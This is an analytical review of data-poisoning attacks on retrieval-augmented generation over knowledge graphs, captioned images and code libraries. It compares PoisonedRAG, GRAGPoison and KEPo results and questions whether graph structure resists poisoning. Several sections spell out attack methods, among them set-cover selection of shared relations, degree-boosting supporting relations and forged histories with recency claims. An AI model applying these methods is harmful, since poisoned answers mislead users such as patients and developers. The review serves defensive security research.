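# Poisoning Knowledge-Graph, Multimodal and Code Retrieval

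## How retrieval from graphs, images and code works, and what poisoning it means

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a store of outside material for items relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from both the question and the retrieved material. The method goes back to Lewis and Perez (2020), who combined the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with an external memory in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They did this because, when a model relies on its parameters alone, its claims are hard to trace to a source and its knowledge is hard to update.

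An external store is easy to update because people can add to it, and poisoning exploits this. Poisoning means adding or altering content in a source that a model retrieves from, so that the model's answers become wrong or unsafe. Early research dealt with stores of text passages. Systems now also retrieve from knowledge graphs, collections of captioned images and libraries of code, and researchers disagree about whether the added structure makes these sources harder or easier to poison than plain text.

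### Text passages and the two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point and covers the text case. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system has a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever's encoders turn the question and each stored text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that related texts get similar numbers. The retriever scores each stored text by how similar its embedding is to the question's, for example by the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the k highest-scoring texts. The language model receives the question, those k texts and a standing instruction to use them.

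The attacker chooses M target questions and a false answer for each, R₁ to R_M. They then add a set of poison texts Γ to the clean database D, and try to make this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) · Σ 1[ answer to Qᵢ, using texts retrieved from D ∪ Γ, equals Rᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the share of target questions on which the attack works. The problem is hard to solve directly, so Zou and colleagues break it into two conditions that each poison text should meet.

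Their retrieval condition is that the text must be among the k texts that the retriever returns, so its embedding has to be close to the question's. Their generation condition is that the text must lead the model to the false answer. They test this by checking whether the model gives the false answer when the poison text is its only context. A text that works alone is more likely to work when unpoisoned texts surround it.

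The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high in the search but contain no false answer, while a convincing false passage may differ too much from the question's wording to rank. *PoisonedRAG* addresses this by joining two parts end to end in each poison text, one for each condition. With five such texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack produced the chosen answer on 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset. A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limits the attacker to one text per question.

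Both conditions also apply to graphs, images and code, but the object that has to match the question changes, and so does the form in which the poison reaches the model.

### Curated graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Cardiff, locatedIn, Wales). *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs this example with a second triple, (Wales, containedIn, United Kingdom). A system that follows the two in order can conclude that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom, although neither triple contains that fact. The literature calls such chains reasoning paths, and they are much of the reason for using a graph.

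Wikidata and SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms, are curated graphs, meaning that people maintain them as databases of triples. To answer a question from such a graph, the system first selects a small set of relevant triples. Some retrievers rank triples by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. Others have a language model propose a sequence of relations that would answer the question, such as locatedIn followed by containedIn, and then search the graph for chains that match. The system usually gives the selected triples to the language model as text, although some systems also include a numerical encoding of the subgraph.

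When the retriever follows paths through the graph, a false triple must lie on a plausible path from an entity in the question to a wrong answer to be retrieved, but it doesn't need to resemble the question's wording.

### Extracted graphs and Microsoft GraphRAG

A language model builds an extracted graph from ordinary documents, so an outsider who wants to influence the graph writes text instead of editing triples. Extracted and curated graphs are easy to confuse because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, many papers use "GraphRAG" for retrieval from both. "Graph-based retrieval" is a safer name for the whole family.

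Microsoft GraphRAG is the best-known system for extracted graphs. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes how it prepares a corpus before anyone asks a question.

The software first cuts the documents into chunks. Longer chunks cost less because they need fewer calls to the language model, but the model then tends to miss information near the start of the chunk.

Next, the model lists the important entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, and briefly describes each. The paper's example is a passage about a fictional chipmaker, NeoChip, which Quantum Systems acquired in 2016 and whose shares have just begun trading. The model extracts both companies as entities, along with a relationship: Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded. The model infers this relationship, which the passage never quite states. Edge and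 colleagues accept that this kind of extraction summarizes the text and may produce relationships that are only implicit in it. The model can also extract "claims", which are short factual statements about an entity, such as a date or an event.

A company like NeoChip would appear in many chunks, so the third step merges its mentions. In the published version, the software treats two mentions as the same entity when their names match exactly. The language model then condenses all the descriptions of that entity into one. Relationships are merged the same way, and the number of times a relationship recurs becomes the weight of its edge in the graph.

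The fourth step groups closely connected entities in the graph into communities. GraphRAG applies the Leiden algorithm repeatedly, splitting each community into smaller ones until no further split is possible. The result is a hierarchy, with broad communities at the top and narrow ones at the bottom.

Finally, the model writes a community summary for each cluster. If a large cluster's descriptions don't all fit in the model's context window, the software adds them edge by edge until the window is full, starting with the edges whose two endpoints have the most connections in total. At higher levels, it replaces detailed descriptions with the summaries of smaller clusters when space runs out.

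If someone plants a sentence in a source document, a language model can rewrite it several times before any user asks a question.

### Local search, global search and LightRAG

Global search is for questions about the whole corpus, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" GraphRAG shuffles the community summaries, divides them into batches and has the model draft a partial answer from each batch and score the draft's helpfulness from 0 to 100. It discards drafts that score 0, sorts the rest by score and puts the best into a final prompt, from which the model writes the answer. That prompt does not include the original passages.

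Local search is for questions about particular things, such as the healing properties of chamomile, the example in Microsoft's *Local Search*. The system compares the question with the stored entity descriptions and finds the closest entities in the graph. It then collects neighboring entities, relationships, community summaries and the original text chunks that mention those entities. It ranks this material and trims it to fit one context window. An original passage can still reach the model, but only through an entity that matched the question. Microsoft's *Introducing DRIFT Search* describes a method that combines global and local search. It compares the question with community summaries first, then runs follow-up questions through a form of local search.

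*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more efficient alternative that also extracts entities and relationships with a language model and merges duplicates. LightRAG then gives each node and edge a key, which is a word or short phrase for searching, and a value, which is a paragraph summarizing the relevant snippets. An entity has one key, its name, while a relationship can have several, including broad themes that the model supplies. LightRAG builds no communities, as *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) notes, so it has no community summaries.

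LightRAG has the language model extract keywords from a question at two levels, names and themes. It matches names, as in "Who wrote 'Pride and Prejudice'?", to entities. It matches themes, as in "How does artificial intelligence influence modern education?", to the keys of relationships. It then adds the immediate neighbors of these matches. According to *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), it next trims the result to a token budget, traces the remaining entities and relationships back to their source chunks, and includes those chunks in the prompt.

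The systems also differ in how they take in new documents. LightRAG processes a new document separately and adds its nodes and edges to the existing graph. Methods that cluster entities into communities need to rebuild the whole structure, according to *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A planted document would presumably take effect sooner in a system like LightRAG.

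### Images with captions

To compare a typed question with a photograph, a retriever must place both in the same vector space. A joint embedding provides that space, and CLIP is the standard example. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet.

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that each training step takes a batch of N matching image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, giving an N × N table. Training adjusts both encoders so that each image is most similar to its own text and each text to its own image. Afterwards, the phrase "a photo of a cat" has an embedding very similar to that of a photograph of a cat.

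*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan et al., 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks what colors the furniture brand Branch sells its chairs in. The retriever compares the embedding of the question with the embeddings of the stored product photographs and returns the N best-matching image–caption pairs. A second model, the reranker, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether each pair is relevant, and the system keeps the K pairs with the highest probability of "Yes". A third model uses these pairs to answer the customer's question.

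In this setup, the first search uses only the images, and the captions are used only for reranking. A poisoned pair therefore needs an image close to the question in CLIP's embedding space, and the image and caption together must pass the reranker and support the false answer. This is one more requirement than a poisoned text must meet in the basic pipeline.

Some systems accept a photograph as part of the question. For example, a user might upload a picture and ask which building it shows. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies these systems, in which the retriever compares the user's image and text, as a pair, with stored image-text pairs. It applies the retrieval and generation conditions from *PoisonedRAG* to these pairs.

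### Code libraries

In retrieval-augmented code generation, the system shows the model similar code from a library of examples before the model writes its own. For example, if a developer asks for a function that turns "7 October 2026" into "2026-10-07", the retriever might find two older functions that convert dates, and the system adds them to the prompt. The model then writes a new function, probably along the same lines. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* that these libraries often draw on public code repositories, which are usually open to anyone. The retrieved material can also include documentation, patches and security advice, according to *CodePoisonRAG* (2026).

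For code, the generation condition requires only that the model reuse a pattern from the retrieved example, since the example makes no claim for the model to accept or reject. Lin and colleagues mention `gets`, an old C input function that programmers regard as insecure. If a retrieved example calls it, the new code may call it too. The resulting program can be unsafe and still do exactly what the developer asked for, so the developer has little reason to check it further.

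### The usual attacker

The attacker in this literature can add content to the source but cannot change the model or the retriever. For text retrieval, Zou and colleagues consider an attacker who edits Wikipedia pages, posts false news on the web, or works inside the company that owns the database. The attacker cannot read the database or send questions to the model. They may or may not know the retriever's parameters, but sometimes knowing them is realistic because many systems use retrievers that anyone can download.

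Other researchers keep this outline and vary the details. The extracted-graph attacker in the table comes from *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Work | What the attacker adds | What the attacker knows | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Text passages | The questions; in one setting, the retriever | Five passages per question in the main result |
| Zhao and colleagues | Triples in a curated graph | The questions and the whole graph, but not the correct answers | A small fixed number of triples per question |
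| Liang and colleagues | Text in the corpus behind an extracted graph | The questions only | A limited amount of text, which several questions can share |
| Ha and colleagues | Image–text pairs | The questions; depending on the setting, none, one or all of the models | One pair per question, or one or five pairs for all questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Image–text pairs | The questions; in one setting, the retriever | Five pairs per question in the main result |
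| Lin and colleagues | Unsafe code examples | The developers' requests in one setting, not in the other | From one example per request to a share of the whole library |

Some of these differences follow from the source. An attacker can read all of Wikidata, so Zhao and colleagues reasonably let theirs inspect the graph. They limit the attacker to adding triples made from entities and relations already in the graph, arguing that deletions often need special permission and unfamiliar entities attract attention. The attacker in Liang and colleagues' paper cannot see the graph and has to guess from the questions which entities and relationships it will contain.

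Nearly all of these attackers know in advance what users will ask, an assumption that is generous to the attacker, at least for exact wording. Lin and colleagues drop it in one of their two settings, where the attacker plants unsafe examples for common programming tasks and hopes that some request will match. The attackers' budgets are also hard to compare, since five passages, five triples and five captioned images are very different amounts of content.

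### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the attack succeeds, but papers define success differently. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the false answer the attacker chose. Liang and colleagues define both versions, and *PoisonedRAG* uses the targeted one.

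An attack's success is harder to define when a system gives more than one answer, as graph systems often do. A response that lists the attacker's answer next to the correct one misleads the user less than one that gives only the attacker's answer. Zhao and colleagues require, as part of the attacker's goal, that the correct answer be absent. A strict definition of success would also require the attacker's answer to be present.

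This table uses five questions about where five invented companies have their head offices. Untargeted success means the response omits the correct city, targeted success means it includes the attacker's city, and strict success requires both.

| Correct city | Attacker's city | Response | Untargeted | Targeted | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | York | "York" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lima | Quito | "Lima or Quito" | No | Yes | No |
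| Oslo | Bergen | "Trondheim" | Yes | No | No |
| Rome | Milan | "Rome" | No | No | No |
| Cairo | Luxor | The system declines to answer | Yes | No | No |
| **Success rate** | | | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The same five responses give three quite different rates. The 60% untargeted rate also depends on the grading. If a response has to match the correct answer exactly, "Lima or Quito" is wrong too, and the rate rises to 80%. The refusal in the last row counts as an untargeted success although it gives the user no false information, which is a good reason to report the refusal rate (here 20%) separately.

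Untargeted success rates also count mistakes the system would have made without an attack. If a system normally gets 30% of its questions wrong, an attack that does nothing will show an untargeted success rate of about 30%. Zhao and colleagues give each question specific false answers partly for this reason, since a response that matches one of them is much more likely to come from the attack.

A coding task has no single correct answer to compare the output with. Lin and colleagues measure the share of generated programs that contain any vulnerability, so their measure is closest to the untargeted one. It should be interpreted with the same caution, because language models also write insecure code without poisoning.

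## The view that graph structure protects against poisoning

Many people expect a knowledge graph to be harder to poison than a collection of passages. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (HE, 2026) describes the underlying intuition that structure is harder to fabricate than prose. Anyone can write a false sentence, but a false fact in a graph must also connect to the right entities before a retriever will find it.

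The best support for this view comes from two papers whose main purpose is to attack graph systems. Liang and colleagues ran the passage attack PoisonedRAG against extracted graphs and found that it worked less often than against plain text retrieval. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same in *KEPo*. Both groups explain why and present attacks of their own that work better. Schema constraints, which are rules on which triples are allowed, may further protect curated graphs, but these two papers are about extracted graphs.

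### Why a planted passage may fail in a graph

**Extraction may drop the planted claim.** In the version of PoisonedRAG that both papers describe, the part of each planted text that helps it rank comes from the target question. Chen and colleagues point out that this part usually contains no complete triple. A question such as "Who founded the company?" states no fact, so the model that builds the graph has little to extract from it. According to Liang and colleagues, that model may also leave out the false answer. Even if the model extracts the answer, the ranking part is much less useful, because local search compares the question with entity descriptions rather than the original passages.

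Extraction is not a complete barrier, though, because local search also gives the model original text chunks. Liang and colleagues used settings that reserve half of the context for these chunks.

**Conflicting clean text may outweigh it.** Liang and colleagues say that when the indexing model sees a correct claim and a false one in the same context window, it tends to write an accurate description. Chen and colleagues express a similar idea through conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has just read a text X:

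C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p(Y | X) is the probability that the model assigns to Y after reading X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. If the model gives each token of Y a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each token 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A claim that contradicts the existing facts should have high perplexity, and Chen and colleagues argue that such claims fit badly into the graph and carry little weight in the answer. The formula is meant to explain the model's behavior, and GraphRAG doesn't compute it or use it to reject claims. The argument assumes that the corpus covers the subject. If no clean document discusses how to treat a disease, a planted treatment has no clean text to contradict.

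**New entities have few links and rank low.** Liang and colleagues give the example of a question about how to mitigate the Stuxnet malware. Answering it correctly requires knowing that Stuxnet uses a technique called DLL Injection and that a measure called Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates that technique. A planted passage might instead connect Stuxnet directly to User Training. Microsoft GraphRAG ranks relationships partly by how many links the entities at each end have (their degree). DLL Injection probably has many, while an entity that appears only in the planted passage has few, so the false relationship is less likely to reach the prompt. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a false answer that already has many links in the graph.

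According to Chen and colleagues, planted claims with weak ties to the rest of the graph tend to end up in small, disconnected communities, which rank low in retrieval. This matters most for global search, which answers from community summaries.

All four explanations are plausible, but neither paper reports how often each one stopped a PoisonedRAG text. The evidence is mostly the overall fall in attack success rate.

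### How PoisonedRAG performs on graphs

Liang and colleagues tested about 300 questions from each of four datasets, mostly questions that require connecting two facts. One dataset, MuSiQue, is public. They built the other three from Wikipedia pages about places, a medical knowledge graph called Hetionet, and ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques. For each question, the attacker added five texts of at most 30 tokens each. The attack success rates are untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. nano-GraphRAG is a small open-source reimplementation of Microsoft GraphRAG.

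| Dataset | Plain retrieval | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG | nano-GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Geographical | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% | 62.5% |
| Medical | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% | 65.7% |

The rate is lower on every graph system, but the size of the drop varies a lot. On Microsoft GraphRAG, the rate falls by about 30 points for MuSiQue and cyber-security questions, but by only 11 or 12 points for medical and geographical ones. In every case, more than half of the attacked questions still got a wrong answer.

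The graphs also raise a doubt about the explanation based on few links. The geographical graph has 2,744 entities but only 599 relationships. Each relationship links two entities, so at most 1,198 entities can have a link, and more than half have none. An entity with a single link would hardly stand out there. The medical graph has the most relationships per entity of the four, yet it shows the smallest drop on Microsoft GraphRAG. One would expect a different pattern if ranking by degree explained most of the drop, though four datasets are too few to settle the matter.

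Chen and colleagues found larger drops. They tested on MuSiQue, Graph-Story (based on lesser-known fiction from before the 20th century) and Graph-Medical (based on cancer treatment guidelines). An attack counted as successful only if the response gave the attacker's chosen answer and contained nothing that conflicted with it. The table includes HippoRAG 2, a graph system that ranks material with a version of PageRank, the web search algorithm.

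| System | Graph-Story | Graph-Medical | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 82.9% | 72.2% | 84.2% | 79.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 57.7% | 20.8% | 58.2% | 45.6% |
| nano-GraphRAG, local search | 51.5% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 40.1% |
| LightRAG, local search | 36.8% | 14.8% | 47.6% | 33.1% |
| LightRAG, global search | 28.8% | 13.4% | 39.5% | 27.2% |
| nano-GraphRAG, global search | 15.4% | 10.4% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

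The fall from 79.8% to 10.7% is the most impressive result in favor of graphs. Chen and colleagues say global search is more resistant because a little poison cannot easily dominate a whole community. They label the system "GraphRAG" in their results, but to save money they ran nano-GraphRAG, whose global search, unlike Microsoft's, uses only the highest-ranked communities. They consider the two methods comparable on small datasets but give no attack results for Microsoft's version.

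The strict scoring may also explain some of the low figures on Graph-Medical. One question asks for the main ways to diagnose and monitor rectal cancer. A graph system that draws on many entities could easily list several correct methods alongside the attacker's false ones. That answer would count as a failed attack, even though it would still give a patient false advice.

### Questions the systems would have missed anyway

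Untargeted rates also count a system's ordinary mistakes, and Liang and colleagues don't report how many of the attacked questions each system could answer without poison. Their "clean accuracy" of 100% measures whether answers to questions that weren't attacked stayed the same after the attack.

Counting ordinary mistakes could make the graph look safer than it is. Liang and colleagues built three of the datasets by following paths through GraphRAG's own graph to generate questions. The graph therefore already contained the necessary facts, while the plain retriever had to find them in separate passages. Plain retrieval probably got more of these questions wrong even without poisoning.

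Suppose plain retrieval misses 30% of questions without an attack and the graph system misses 10%. If poison then spoils half of the remaining answers in both systems, the untargeted rates will be 65% and 55%. The graph system appears ten points safer, although both systems are equally easy to mislead. This ten-point difference is close to the gap for the medical and geographical questions.

Ordinary mistakes are much less likely to explain the two larger gaps. Under attack, plain retrieval answered 2.6% of the cyber-security questions correctly and Microsoft GraphRAG answered 31.6%. If the attack were equally effective on both, plain retrieval must have answered less than a tenth as many questions correctly as GraphRAG before the attack. For MuSiQue, it must have answered a little over a quarter as many.

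When Liang and colleagues had a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, write the poison, the success rate on the geographical questions was 34.7% instead of 59.3%. The questions and the target system were the same, so GraphRAG would have missed at most about 35% of the questions without the poison, unless the poison somehow corrected mistakes.

The figures are harder to interpret because a later table in the same paper lists identical PoisonedRAG rates for GraphRAG as *targeted* results on all four datasets. It seems more likely that the table reuses the untargeted figures, since otherwise every wrong answer would have been the one the attacker chose rather than an ordinary mistake.

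Chen and colleagues also calculate the attack's success rate using only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. By this measure, PoisonedRAG's success rate averages 78.3% on plain retrieval, 31.5% on nano-GraphRAG with local search and 8.3% with global search. The drop is as large as before, so the system's ordinary mistakes don't explain it in their experiment.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

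Averaging the two papers would not give a reliable figure for how much a graph cuts PoisonedRAG's success, because their results for nano-GraphRAG are fairly similar on MuSiQue but far apart on medical questions. Both groups attacked nano-GraphRAG with five PoisonedRAG texts per question. On MuSiQue, the success rate was 60.2% in Liang and colleagues and 53.6% with local search in Chen and colleagues. On medical questions, the rates were 59.1% and 15.2%, respectively.

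The two medical tests differ in both corpus and scoring, so averaging their results would mix those differences with whatever effect the graph has. Liang and colleagues generated their corpus from templates, as short sentences that each link a disease to a symptom or a drug, while Chen and colleagues used guidelines written for people to read. One group counts any wrong answer, and the other counts only responses that give the attacker's answer and nothing that contradicts it.

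*Hop-Decayed Influence* (Park, Le and Cooper, 2026) found almost no sign of resistance. On two Wikipedia-based datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded on about 80% of questions against Microsoft GraphRAG and on 81% to 86% against HippoRAG 2. Park and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, but only on questions the system had previously answered correctly, so ordinary mistakes should not have inflated the result. However, they didn't test plain retrieval and give little detail about how they ran PoisonedRAG, so the size of any drop in attack success due to the graph is unknown. Chen and colleagues, using stricter scoring, also tested LightRAG on HotpotQA and found success rates of 45.6% with global search and 55.3% with local search.

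HE similarly criticizes the whole field for judging whether graphs help by comparing separate papers instead of comparing attacks on one system under one scoring rule.

### Poor transfer or real protection

Even if the drop is real, it may have more to do with PoisonedRAG than with graphs. Zou and colleagues designed the attack for passage retrieval. Its lower success on graphs shows that it transfers poorly, and another attack might do much better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the weak results do not make GraphRAG robust, and attribute them to the older attacks' failure to change the graph efficiently. PoisonedRAG was also the baseline that each group's own attack had to beat, so neither group had much reason to adapt it to graphs.

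A second passage attack in the same experiments supports this objection. Chen and colleagues reimplemented the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which uses one text per question instead of five. It averaged 79.9% on plain retrieval, doing as well as PoisonedRAG. With local search, it averaged 54.1% on nano-GraphRAG, compared with PoisonedRAG's 40.1%, and reached 57.8% on LightRAG, compared with 33.1%. On MuSiQue, it fell only from 83.4% on plain retrieval to 79.7% on nano-GraphRAG with local search.

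This attack wasn't designed for graphs either. If the graph provided most of the protection, both attacks should have weakened about equally. Much of PoisonedRAG's drop must therefore depend on how its texts are written. Length could be part of the reason, because Chen and colleagues extended the one-text attack's texts to 100 words to suit their longer questions. Global search on nano-GraphRAG was more resistant, keeping the one-text attack to 18.7% on average.

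An attacker who understood the four reasons for resistance could write complete factual statements, explain away the contradiction with older facts, and add links to well-connected entities. Attacks designed for graphs use these methods and recover much of the lost success.

The protective view is easier to defend if it is limited to attackers who don't expect a graph. Someone who plants false passages on a public website may not know what kind of system will collect them. If they write for plain retrieval and the passages end up in a graph, the attack will probably work less often, especially with global search. The drops measured for PoisonedRAG are reasonable evidence of this, but they are little evidence about an attacker who expects a graph and writes for it.

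## The view that graph structure gives an attacker more reach

PoisonedRAG needs new texts for every question it targets, because each text has to resemble its question. A knowledge graph stores a fact once, as a relation between two entities, and every question that depends on the fact uses that relation. An attacker who falsifies the relation may corrupt all of those answers at once. A graph could therefore be easier to poison than plain text for an attacker who tailors the poisoned text to the graph.

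Liang and colleagues make the best-known case for this view. They describe a "security paradox", in which the indexing and retrieval that resist simple attacks also make new attacks possible. Their attack, GRAGPoison, exploits relations that several target questions share.

In their Stuxnet example, a system needs the fact that Stuxnet uses DLL Injection to answer how to mitigate the malware, how to detect the technique it uses, and which other malware uses the same technique. If the graph names a different technique, all three answers are wrong, even though everything else in the graph is true. The true facts may even make the wrong answers more believable, because the system links the false technique to a real countermeasure against it.

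### Choosing which relations to attack

The first of GRAGPoison's three steps is choosing relations. The attacker sees neither the corpus nor the graph, so they infer from each target question which relations the answer probably requires. They can get this wrong, especially when a question omits a chain's middle entity, as the question about mitigating Stuxnet omits DLL Injection.

A question that needs two facts can go wrong if either is false, so the attacker only has to corrupt one relation per question. They want the smallest set of relations that includes at least one for every question. Mathematicians call this a set-cover problem, and solving it exactly takes too long when there are many relations. GRAGPoison uses a greedy algorithm instead. Let Q(r) be the set of questions that depend on relation r, and U the set of questions that the attacker has not yet covered. Each round picks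 the relation with the largest value of

|Q(r) ∩ U|

which is the number of new questions that the relation would add. The algorithm then removes those questions from U and repeats until none are left.

Suppose there are six questions and three relations. The table shows how many new questions each relation would add in each round, with the algorithm's choice in bold.

| Relation | Questions it serves | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
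|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | **3** | – | – |
| B | 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| C | 5, 6 | 2 | **2** | – |

The algorithm picks A first because A serves three questions. B and C each serve two, but A already covers question 3, so B would add only question 4, while C would add questions 5 and 6. The algorithm therefore picks C next and B last. The three relations together reach all six questions, an average of two questions per relation.

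No smaller set would work here, since question 1 depends only on A, question 4 only on B and question 5 only on C. In larger problems, the greedy algorithm can choose more relations than necessary, although for n questions it never chooses more than 1 + ln n times the minimum. An attacker with a small budget could also follow this order, stop after A and C, and still reach five of the six questions.

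### Injecting and supporting a false relation

Next, the attacker writes text from which the indexing model should extract a competing relation, which starts from the same entity as the true relation but leads to a different entity. For Stuxnet, it would connect the malware to another hacking technique. The text also gives a reason why the new relation replaced the old one, for instance that a later version of the malware works differently.

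The attacker includes the explanation because clean text may contradict the planted claim. A language model that finds both relations can then treat the older one as outdated instead of rejecting one source as wrong.

Finally, the attacker adds supporting relations, which connect the newly named entity to other entities. These raise the false relation's rank in Microsoft GraphRAG, which favors well-connected entities. Suppose DLL Injection has six links and the false technique has only its link to Stuxnet. Both relations include Stuxnet, so their order depends on how many links the other entity has, and the true relation ranks higher. If the attacker adds six supporting relations, the false technique has seven links and its relation ranks above the true one.

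The number of supporting relations an attacker needs for this step depends on how well connected the true entity is. Overtaking an entity with hundreds of links would take far more relations than overtaking one with only a few, unless the attacker chose a false answer that was already prominent in the graph.

### How much GRAGPoison achieved, and with how much text

GRAGPoison succeeded against Microsoft GraphRAG on 89.2% of MuSiQue questions and 96.4% of cyber-security questions, counting any wrong answer as a success. These figures come from the same experiments as the PoisonedRAG results in the table.

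| Attack and system | MuSiQue | Cyber-security |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG on plain retrieval | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| PoisonedRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| GRAGPoison on Microsoft GraphRAG | 89.2% | 96.4% |

GRAGPoison recovers almost all of the success that PoisonedRAG lost on the graph. Its success rate there is within about a point of PoisonedRAG's rate on plain text for each dataset, which suggests that a graph can be about as easy to poison as a text collection. The claim that a graph is *easier* to poison has to rest on how little poison the attacker needs.

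On average, each GRAGPoison poison reached 2.3 to 3.4 questions, depending on the dataset, whereas PoisonedRAG uses five texts for a single question. But tokens per question are a fairer measure of the attack budget than the number of poisons, because a false relation also needs an explanation and supporting relations.

Liang and colleagues claim that GRAGPoison needs 68% less text than PoisonedRAG, but their table shows a saving of about 32% on the geographical questions when GPT-4o writes the poison. GRAGPoison used 104.7 tokens per question there, and PoisonedRAG used 154.2. GRAGPoison therefore used about 68% as much text, so Liang and colleagues may have confused the share used with the share saved.

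Even this saving disappears in some targeted attacks. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, GRAGPoison used more text than PoisonedRAG on both MuSiQue and the geographical questions, probably because sharing helps less when each question needs its own false answer. Replacing DLL Injection with another technique may spoil every question about Stuxnet's methods, but the attacker can't choose each wrong answer separately. They have to accept whatever the rest of the graph links to the false technique or add more relations to change it.

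### What the ablations say about the mechanism

Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributed. Removing the supporting relations lowered the success rate by 40 to 60 points, and removing the claim that the false relation was more recent lowered it by 18.3 points on average. The attacker in these tests had knowledge of the graph, so the parts might matter more or less for an attacker who has to guess the relations.

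The large effect of the supporting relations is the best evidence that GRAGPoison exploits the way GraphRAG ranks material. It also helps explain why PoisonedRAG, whose texts aren't designed to add links, does worse on graphs. But supporting relations also add text about the false entity, which could make its stored description a better match for a question. The ablation doesn't separate this effect from that of the extra links.

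The effect of claimed recency varied much more, from 4.9 points on medical questions to 32.9 on cyber-security questions, possibly because malware changes from one version to the next, so an update sounds natural, while an announcement that a disease has new symptoms sounds strange. A claim of recency also depends on the model having no good reason to trust the older text more. GRAGPoison's success on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7% when Liang and colleagues added source labels.

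### Where the shared relations come from

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that GRAGPoison's efficiency depends on how many target questions share a relation. In their experiments, this overlap depends partly on the datasets, since most of the questions follow paths through the graph and some of the graphs are small.

The geographical graph, for example, has only 599 relationships. About 300 questions that each use two of them make roughly 600 uses. If those uses were spread as evenly as possible, each relationship would be used in about one question, but because the questions follow connected paths, some relationships must be used in several. Very few of the same number of questions would overlap if they were drawn at random from a graph with a million relationships.

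People ask many questions about a few popular companies, medicines and politicians, so real questions could overlap more than the ones in these datasets. An attacker could also choose a subject first and then target every likely question about it. Measuring the real overlap would require a log of real questions. Until someone does that, the figure of 2.3 to 3.4 questions per poison has been shown only for these four datasets.

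### KEPo's forged histories

KEPo, short for Knowledge Evolution Poison, gives the planted claim a much longer history. Chen and colleagues designed it to connect false claims to facts already in the graph. Unlike the attacker in GRAGPoison, theirs can send questions to the system, and begins by asking the target question to learn the system's normal answer.

The attacker starts with the facts in that answer and finds or infers a date for them. A language model then writes a false claim with a later date, normally the date of the attack, and a passage explaining how the false claim replaced the true one. The model also invents an earlier state of affairs and explains how it led to the true fact. Details such as references to authoritative reports make the text more convincing.

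An attacker might want the system to give York as the location of a company's head office when it is in Leeds. The attacker could forge a history in which the company started in Bradford, moved to Leeds as it grew, and left for York this year. Because this false text includes the true fact, the indexing model is more likely to connect York to entities already in the graph. If the system retrieves both cities, the dates make York look like the current answer.

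Like KEPo, GRAGPoison uses text saying that one fact replaced another. But GRAGPoison targets a relation that many questions share and adds links to raise its rank, while basic KEPo writes a separate history for each question. Basic KEPo's success is therefore evidence that an attacker can overcome a graph's resistance, but only indirect evidence that one poison can reach many questions.

### The perplexity argument

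Chen and colleagues justify the forged history with conditional perplexity, the measure of how surprising one text is after another. Let F be the true fact, P the false claim and L the passage that leads from F to P. If P has n tokens and the attacker plants it alone, its perplexity is

C-PPL(P | F) = p(P | F)^(−1/n)

If L also has n tokens, the perplexity of the passage and the claim together is

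C-PPL(L, P | F) = [p(L | F) · p(P | L, F)]^(−1/2n)

The argument then makes two assumptions about these probabilities. It assumes that P follows so naturally from L that p(P | L, F) is close to 1, so that this term drops out. It also assumes that a model would find L more likely than P after reading F, because L is a gradual transition and P is a direct contradiction. The combined perplexity must then be less than

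p(P | F)^(−1/2n)

which is the square root of the perplexity of the claim alone. If the claim alone had a perplexity of 10, adding the history would bring the figure below 3.2. Chen and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that adding the invented earlier state lowers it further.

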